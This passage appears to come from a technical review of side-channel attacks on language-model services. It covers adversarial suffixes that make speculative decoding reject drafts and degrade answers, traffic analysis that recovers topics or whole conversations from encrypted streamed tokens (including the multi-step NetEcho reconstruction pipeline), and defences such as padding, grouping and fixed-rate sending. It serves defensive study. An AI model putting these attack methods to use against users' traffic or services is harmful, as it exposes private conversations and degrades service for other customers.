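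Two papers from earlier in 2026 report attacks that preserve answers better. *Mistletoe* (Sun, Dai and colleagues, 2026) searches for a new suffix for each prompt, and Wang and colleagues use one short suffix for many prompts. The table compares their results on school mathematics, although they used different models and drafters.

| Attack | Length of suffix | Fall in tokens per cycle | Effect on answers |
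|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, May 2026 | 20 tokens | 28.8% | Much less natural text in the one detailed test |
| Wang and colleagues, July 2026 | 5 tokens | 38.9% | Accuracy fell from 82.1% to 80.2% |
| Jones and colleagues, October 2026 | 20 tokens | 18.5% | Accuracy fell by 39.1% in relative terms |

Sun and colleagues claim to preserve output quality, but their own measurements cast doubt on this. In the detailed test, perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a language model, rose from 2.5 to 49.2. They also report that about half of the speedup disappeared, but some of those timings look unreliable. For Medusa on Vicuna-13B, they measured a 3.26-times speedup with only 2.48 tokens per cycle. Each cycle should take at least as long as an ordinary run of the target model, so the speedup should not exceed the number of tokens per cycle.

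The suffix from Wang and colleagues raised the average time per mathematics answer by 62.3%, from 26.05 to 42.29 seconds. Generation speed fell by 36.1%, which alone would add about 56% to the time, so the answers probably also got longer. The fall in speed is a more reliable figure than the times, which are hard to reconcile with the stated limit of 512 tokens per answer. Generating 512 tokens would take about six seconds at the normal speed.

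The same suffix made answers to other tasks worse. Programming answers took 141.8% longer, but generation speed fell by only 30.5%, so much of the extra time must have come from longer output. The share of correct programs fell from 82.9% to 68.3%, and summaries lost most of their overlap with the reference summaries. Jones and colleagues note that the study's prompt template puts the suffix after the marker that opens the model's turn, where someone writing a document normally couldn't place it.

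At worst, a rejection attack cancels the speedup and adds the time spent on useless drafts. Wang and colleagues suggest that a server could monitor the acceptance rate and switch to ordinary decoding when it drops sharply, which would save the drafting time but not restore the speedup. The effect on a busy service is uncertain, because Jones and colleagues processed one request at a time. Speculation saves less time under load, so an attacker has less speedup to cancel, but checking rejected guesses could slow other customers' requests in the same batch.

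The timing leak could eventually make rejection attacks possible without white-box access. Jones and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that an attacker might use the delays in a streamed answer to see how many guessed tokens are accepted, and then improve a suffix by trial and error on a live service.

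## What do padding, grouping and fixed-rate sending hide, and what do they cost?

Padding hides packet sizes, fixed-rate sending hides the delays between tokens, and grouping blurs both. None of these defences alone removes every sign of speculative decoding. Sending packets of equal size at a fixed rate removes nearly every sign, but the service must also hide when the answer ends, and its users lose much of the speed they gained from speculation. The protections providers have described are weaker. Most add random padding and leave the timing unchanged.

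| Defence | What it hides | What an observer can still use | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding packets to one size | Token lengths and tokens per packet | Delays, number of packets | Bandwidth |
| Random padding | Exact sizes | Average sizes, delays, number of packets | Bandwidth |
| Token grouping | Individual cycles | The size and timing of each group | Text appears in jumps |
| Injected packets | Which packets are real | Patterns that survive the noise | Bandwidth |
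| Fixed-rate sending | Delays between tokens | Duration, and sizes unless padded | Slower text or more bandwidth |
| Sending the answer whole | Everything within the answer | Total time and total size | A long wait |
| Turning speculation off | Tokens per cycle | Token lengths, answer length | Slower, more expensive answers |

### Padding

Wei and colleagues tested padding on their 50 medical questions. In the strict version, they padded the text in every packet to 1,024 bytes, a size they chose because some drafting methods can produce up to 128 tokens in one cycle. The attack's accuracy fell to between 2% and 4%, compared with 2% for guessing, and the amount of text data grew 230-fold.

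That multiple overstates the extra data sent because it leaves out the wrapper around the text. With a wrapper of 150 bytes, like the one around each Claude 3 token in 2024, a whole packet would grow only about 7.6 times. An answer of 400 such packets would take less than half a megabyte. A service whose cycles never yield more than five tokens could also pad its packets to a much smaller size.

Padding packets to equal size does not hide how many are sent. If each packet holds the tokens from one cycle, a 300-token answer in the earlier worked example takes about 89 packets on easy text and 182 on hard text. The near-chance accuracy suggests that the classifier learned little from the packet count or was not given it.

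Random padding adds less data but gives weaker protection. Wei and colleagues added a random number of bytes to each packet, up to a fixed maximum. The table shows the attack's accuracy on the mixed questions at a temperature of 0.8, with 20 recordings per question.

| Maximum padding | LADE | REST | BiLD | Size of text data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 100% | 49.2% | Unchanged |
| 6 bytes | 25.6% | 90.4% | 26.8% | 1.5 to 1.9 times |
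| 12 bytes | 13.6% | 75.6% | 11.6% | 2.0 to 2.8 times |
| 24 bytes | 8.4% | 48.0% | 5.2% | 3.1 to 4.6 times |
| 48 bytes | 3.6% | 27.2% | 4.8% | 5.1 to 8.2 times |

With up to 48 bytes of padding, the attacks on LADE and BiLD were close to chance, but the attack on REST still identified more than a quarter of the questions. It identified 34.4% of the questions about symptoms. The padding increased the text data by up to 8.7 times.

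Random padding has a basic weakness, which is that an observer can average it out. Padding of 0 to 48 bytes has a standard deviation of about 14 bytes. In the worked example, at 5 bytes per token, a cycle produces about 17 bytes of easy text or 8 bytes of hard text. The noise easily hides this difference of 9 bytes in a single packet. Over n packets, however, the noise in the average size shrinks to

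14 / √n

which is only 1.4 bytes after 100 packets. Random padding can therefore hide individual bursts while still revealing whether a long answer was mostly easy or mostly hard.

The padding must also suit the packet format. *NetEcho* describes an 804-byte DeepSeek packet that held three tokens totalling 12 letters, each token in its own wrapper of about 264 bytes. Adding up to 48 random bytes per token would disguise the length of the text, but packets with one, two and three tokens would still differ by about 200 bytes or more, so an observer could easily count the tokens.

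In *NetEcho*'s simulations, padding reduced the attack's accuracy to what token counts alone had given. For medical topics, accuracy was still 72.6% on DeepSeek's API but close to chance on GPT-4o's. Padding individual tokens is therefore much more effective when the number of tokens per packet does not depend on the text.

### Grouping

A service can group its output by cycles, which leaves the signal in the packet sizes, or by tokens, which leaves it in the delays between packets. In the worked example, a server that groups 20 cycles sends a packet every 1.2 seconds regardless of the text, but each packet holds about 67 tokens on easy text and 33 on hard text. A server that groups 20 tokens fills a packet in about 0.36 seconds on easy text and 0.73 seconds on hard text.

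When Wei and colleagues grouped 20 cycles into each packet, accuracy fell from 65% to 9.2% for LADE and from 49.2% to 11.2% for BiLD, but only from 100% to 52% for REST. When ChatGPT had reworded the questions, the attack on REST still succeeded 17.6% of the time. Grouping adds no data and can save some by using fewer wrappers. However, it makes users wait longer, and 1.2 seconds is a noticeable pause between pieces of text.

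McDonald and Bar Or simulated grouping by merging packets in their recordings from commercial services. They conclude that groups of at least five tokens removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested. The exception was GPT-4o-mini, where the attack's score fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%, compared with about 46% for guessing. They could not explain why.

Evidence from services that already grouped their tokens is mixed. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 Plus sent about 4.4 tokens at a time, yet in a projected search for one conversation in 10,000, precision was still 100% when the classifier caught 20% of the targets. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent about 18 tokens at a time, and projected precision was 100% when the classifier caught 5% of the targets but only 4% when it caught 10%. Larger groups seem to make a rare topic harder to find, but all these projections are uncertain because they rest on few background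 questions, and other differences between the two models may also have contributed.

### Injected packets

A server can also mix fake packets with the real ones, which does not delay the text because every real packet still leaves as soon as it is ready. McDonald and Bar Or simulated fake packets with realistic sizes, at random intervals that averaged half the usual delay. Traffic grew to two or three times its original volume.

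The attack's score on GPT-4o-mini fell from 98.1% to 93.3%. When the classifiers used sizes alone, the score fell from 90.0% to 72.1% for Grok 3 mini and from 87.8% to 70.8% for DeepSeek-R1 on Microsoft's service. When they used delays alone, the score fell less, from 83.6% to 75.9% for GPT-4.1 nano on Microsoft's service, and hardly changed for Gemini 1.5 Flash or Mistral Large.

*NetEcho* inserted copies of real packets at random positions. Adding 20% more packets reduced topic accuracy by only about 2 percentage points on average. With 50% more, accuracy on DeepSeek's API fell to about 23%, but a chatbot built on GPT-4o still leaked the legal topic 90.1% of the time. On one vLLM chatbot, accuracy on medical topics was 68.8% with 1% more packets, 94.0% with 5% and 30.0% with 20%. Results this erratic don't show how many fake packets a service needs. An attacker who trained on traffic that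 already contained fake packets might do better.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* argues that an effective defence must change the whole pattern of traffic, because sizes, delays and bursts carry overlapping information. Fixed-rate sending comes closest to doing this.

### Fixed-rate sending

Carlini and Nasr propose that the server send one token at a time, at fixed intervals. If no token is ready, it sends an empty message. If several are ready, it sends one and holds back the rest. The empty messages must be the same size as the real ones, or an observer could ignore them.

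With fixed-rate sending, a shorter interval reduces delay but uses more bandwidth. Using delays they measured on GPT-4o, Carlini and Nasr estimate that sending every 10 milliseconds adds almost no delay but increases bandwidth by 50% to 300%. Sending every 80 milliseconds adds less than 10% to bandwidth and delays each token by 4 to 13 milliseconds.

These two estimates are hard to reconcile if every message holds one token. An increase of 50% to 300% at 10-millisecond intervals implies that real tokens became ready every 15 to 40 milliseconds on average. A server that sent one every 80 milliseconds would fall 40 to 65 milliseconds further behind with each token. Carlini and Nasr may have defined the delay differently, so the low delay at 80 milliseconds is best treated as a rough estimate.

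They also write that this defence stops their attacks completely, but they report only its costs and don't report testing an attack on the protected traffic. The worked example lets us check the claim by calculation, though not by measurement. A cycle lasts 60 milliseconds and yields 3.36 easy tokens or 1.65 hard ones. The table shows when a 300-token answer ends, counting from the start of generation.

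| Sending method | Easy text | Hard text |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as tokens are ready | 5.4 seconds | 10.9 seconds |
| One token every 20 milliseconds | 6.0 seconds | 10.9 seconds |
| One token every 40 milliseconds | 12.0 seconds | About 12.1 seconds |

If the server sends one message every 20 milliseconds, it produces easy tokens faster than it can send them, so the last of the 300 tokens leaves after 6 seconds. It produces a hard token only every 36.4 milliseconds on average and fills the gaps with empty messages. An observer cannot tell which messages are empty but can see that the stream of hard tokens lasts almost twice as long.

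An answer's duration still reveals far less than hundreds of separate delays, and an observer can use it to tell easy text from hard only with some idea of the answer's length. Carlini and Nasr fixed the length at 150 tokens in their two-prompt test on open systems. In a test like that, duration alone could distinguish an easy answer, at about 3 seconds, from a hard one, at about 5.5 seconds. Their claim of complete protection is therefore too strong when the interval between sends is short.

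Sending one token every 40 milliseconds almost removes the timing difference. A run of rejected guesses early in a hard answer can still leave a few slots empty, which adds about a tenth of a second on average. Holding back the first few tokens would hide most of that delay. At this interval, users receive text at the speed of ordinary decoding, which also takes 40 milliseconds per token in this example. The provider still benefits because the target model runs about 89 or 182 times instead of 300, and the server can work on other requests while finished tokens wait to be sent.

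The right interval also depends on load. If a busy server takes 120 milliseconds per cycle, hard tokens become ready about every 73 milliseconds. With 40-millisecond intervals, the easy answer would still end after about 12 seconds, but the hard one would end after almost 22. The provider would have to choose an interval long enough for its busiest hours, or change the interval on a schedule that does not depend on any user's text.

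Even a steady stream reveals the number of tokens if it stops with the last one. The attack by Zhang and colleagues on translations and classifications relied on that number. The server can partly hide it by sending empty messages until the total reaches the next multiple of, say, 100. Answers of 201 to 300 tokens would then appear equally long, and the server would send about 50 extra messages per answer on average. Users would not wait for these, because their text would already be complete.

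### Splitting packets, sending answers whole and turning speculation off

Wei and colleagues suggest, but did not test, splitting each cycle's tokens into separate packets and spreading them over the time the next cycle takes. With spreading alone, the spacing would still reveal the number of tokens, since five tokens would leave 12 milliseconds apart and two tokens 30 milliseconds apart. They therefore also suggest limiting the number of packets per cycle and carrying extra tokens over to later cycles. If the server also sends an empty packet whenever it has too few tokens, this becomes fixed-rate sending.

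Sending the whole answer at once leaves only the total size and the total time, but together these give an average speed. An observer who sees 1,500 bytes arrive after 5.4 seconds can infer easier text than if the same amount took 10.9 seconds. The server could pad the answer and release it only at certain times. With m possible release times, the choice of time can reveal at most

log₂ m

bits, or 2 bits for four possible times. The drawback is that the user stares at an empty screen for the whole wait. Microsoft nevertheless recommends answers without streaming to users who worry about privacy. This makes more sense for a program that processes the answer automatically than for a person reading along.

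Turning speculation off removes the variation in tokens per cycle. In the worked example, every 300-token answer would take 12 seconds, as it does with fixed-rate sending at 40 milliseconds, but the provider would also lose its savings in computing. Answer lengths would stay visible, and a server that had been sending each cycle's tokens in one packet would expose the length of every token. If a provider turned speculation off only for sensitive subjects, the slower rhythm would mark those conversations as sensitive.

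Changing the text can also weaken a fingerprint. In the benchmark, rewording the prompts reduced the accuracy of identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%, still far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten models. Varying the temperature also lowered accuracy, though not consistently. Neither change uses extra bandwidth, but an application that rewrites a user's question risks changing its meaning.

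### What formal guarantees can promise

Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic*, prove that some leakage is unavoidable when a system puts efficiency first. Their theorem compares two kinds of message and gives a minimum for the information that traffic reveals about which one a user sent:

I(X; Y) ≥ (1 / (2 ln 2)) × (ρ × [Δ − 2LC] / 2)²

X is the kind of message, Y is what the observer sees, and I(X; Y) is the information that Y gives about X, in bits. Δ is how much the average of some traffic statistic differs between the two kinds of message before the traffic reaches the network. C measures how much the traffic changes on its way to the network, including any changes made by a defence. L is how strongly the statistic can respond to those changes, and ρ is the share of Δ that the observer can still measure.

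In the worked example, long pauses made up about 30% of the delays on easy text and 61% on hard text, so Δ = 0.31. With no defence (C = 0) and a perfect observer (ρ = 1), the theorem guarantees a leak of at least 0.017 bits, compared with 1 bit for a full answer to a yes-or-no question. The real leak can be much larger than this minimum, but the theorem does not show that an attack would work well.

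The theorem applies only when Δ is larger than 2LC, meaning that the defence changes the traffic too little to cover the difference. The "inevitability" in the title is therefore limited to such defences. A server that sends equal packets at a fixed rate for a fixed time makes large changes to the traffic, so the theorem sets no minimum for it.

Research on website fingerprinting has produced defences with this higher overhead. BuFLO sends packets of one size at a fixed rate for at least a minimum time. Tamaraw uses a separate rate for each direction and extends each transfer to a whole number of blocks, which gives a provable upper limit on an attack's accuracy. Adding empty messages up to the next multiple of 100, as suggested above, follows the same principle. Walkie-Talkie makes pairs of websites look alike, using about 31% more bandwidth and adding about 34% more delay on average. The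 overhead would be different for a language-model service, since a web page usually arrives in large bursts while an answer arrives slowly in small pieces.

NetShaper, from 2024, offers a guarantee that operators can adjust. It changes packet sizes and times at regular intervals so that similar streams of traffic become hard to distinguish. The guarantee uses differential privacy. For any two streams A and B that count as similar, and any set of patterns the observer might see,

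P(pattern | A) ≤ e^ε × P(pattern | B) + δ

A smaller ε gives more privacy but requires more bandwidth or delay. With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an observer who initially put the probability of A rather than B at 1% could raise it to at most about 2.7% after one message. The protection weakens as messages accumulate. The simplest calculation gives ε = 10 after ten messages, which would allow the same observer to become more than 99% confident in A. Users who have long conversations therefore need a much smaller ε per message.

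### What providers have deployed

In March 2024, after the token-length attack, Cloudflare added a random string to its messages in a field called "p". In Cloudflare's example, the token " southern" comes with two extra characters and the shorter token " is" with ten. Customers' software ignores the field, so they don't have to change it. Cloudflare also adds the padding to answers that other companies' models send through its AI Gateway, so it can protect part of the route even if the original provider does nothing.

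McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers about their topic attack in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes that August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Some providers declined to act, and others had not replied by November despite several reminders.

OpenAI protects streamed answers by adding a field of random characters called "obfuscation". OpenAI's *Class*, a reference page for its Ruby library, describes this field as a default in the Chat Completions API, and its *Class ResponseCreateParams.StreamOptions* describes the same default for the Responses API. Developers who trust their network connection can turn the field off to save bandwidth. These pages, from late 2025, contradict *NetEcho*'s October 2025 statement that OpenAI padded only its web chatbot. *NetEcho*'s data may predate the change.

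Microsoft copied OpenAI's padding field for its Azure service, and Mistral added a field called "p" with a similar effect. McDonald and Bar Or recorded GPT-4o-mini traffic on Azure with and without the padding, which lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. McDonald and Bar Or suggest that timing and the running total of packet sizes explain most of the attack's remaining success.

Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, although the classifier still scored 92.9% after the fix. A high score can go with many false alarms when a topic is rare. In the main test, before the fix, the classifier scored 93.4% against the same model on Azure. With one target conversation in 10,000 and a classifier that caught a tenth of the targets, the projected precision was only 2.3%. Microsoft's view is therefore plausible for mass surveillance, but less reassuring for someone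 the observer already suspects.

Even with these fields, a service that sends each token of a burst separately still reveals the burst. No published test appears to measure how well these protections hide speculative decoding.

The websites of the large providers may be better protected than their APIs. *NetEcho* found in 2025 that the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini websites grouped and padded their tokens, so that an observer saw only packets of several thousand bytes. Of the seven common arrangements of model, server and user interface that its researchers examined, they considered only this one fully protected.

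### What *NetEcho* recovered despite these defences

Padding protects only the connection on which the provider adds it. Many companies build a chatbot on another firm's API. The provider sends the padded answer to the company's server, which removes the padding and passes the text on to the user, often one token at a time. Someone on the user's wifi sees only this second, unpadded connection. *NetEcho* reports that popular tools for building chatbots, including Next.js and FastChat, had no built-in support for padding.

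The researchers exploited this gap to reconstruct whole conversations. Their attacker first sends thousands of prompts to the same application and records the answers and traffic. After observing a victim's traffic, the attacker finds the recorded conversations that match it best and gives them as examples to a local language model, which generates a likely answer using only tokens whose lengths fit the victim's packets. A second model guesses the user's prompt. The attacker sends the guesses to the application, compares the resulting traffic with the victim's, and repeats the process up to three times. Attacking 1,200 conversations cost about $55 in API fees and took 150 hours of GPU time.

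*NetEcho* reports an average success rate of 95%, but it defines success generously, as an average similarity of at least 50% between the recovered and the real conversation. The recorded conversations that the attacker retrieved at the start already had about 69% similarity for medical conversations and 52% for legal ones, averaged over the three similarity measures. Many medical prompts followed the same template, so they would resemble one another anyway.

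Letter-level similarity is a stricter measure, where 1 means identical text. For answers about legal documents, the retrieved examples scored 0.416. The table shows the scores after the full attack.

| System | One token per packet | Several tokens per packet |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.896 | 0.707 |
| GPT-4o | 0.857 | 0.493 |
| Qwen3-32B on vLLM, with speculation | 0.940 | 0.719 |

These leaks are serious, especially in the middle column. Scores on medical conversations were lower throughout, at 0.449 and 0.376 for DeepSeek. The attacker had several advantages, including knowing the application and having recorded similar conversations on the same ten topics. A larger test used 100 legal topics and cost $1,000 in API fees. The attacker still identified the topic 92% of the time on a chatbot built on GPT-4o and 80% of the time on the API.

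The difference between the two columns explains why *NetEcho* treats a variable number of tokens per packet as a "passive" defence. When a server puts three tokens into one packet, an observer sees only their combined length and must consider many more possible wordings. Speculative decoding provides this protection as a side effect whenever the server sends each cycle's tokens together.

Wei and colleagues treat the same variation as a leak. Both views are correct, because hiding individual token lengths makes it harder for an attacker to reconstruct the wording, while the changing number of tokens makes it easier to match the answer to a recording.

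In the topic tests, sending several tokens per packet instead of one reduced accuracy on medical topics from 98.2% to 93.7% for DeepSeek, whose packets held a variable number of tokens, and from 92.0% to 73.0% for GPT-4o, which nearly always sent pairs. On legal topics, accuracy fell by 4.2 percentage points for DeepSeek and 8.5 for GPT-4o. The comparison is rough because the models and tokenizers differ, but it fits the idea that variable groups reveal some of the information that grouping hides.

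A provider could keep the benefit without the leak by putting the same number of tokens into every packet, padding the packets to one size, and sending them at a fixed rate. The fixed rate is needed because, with speculation, packets fill faster on easy text.
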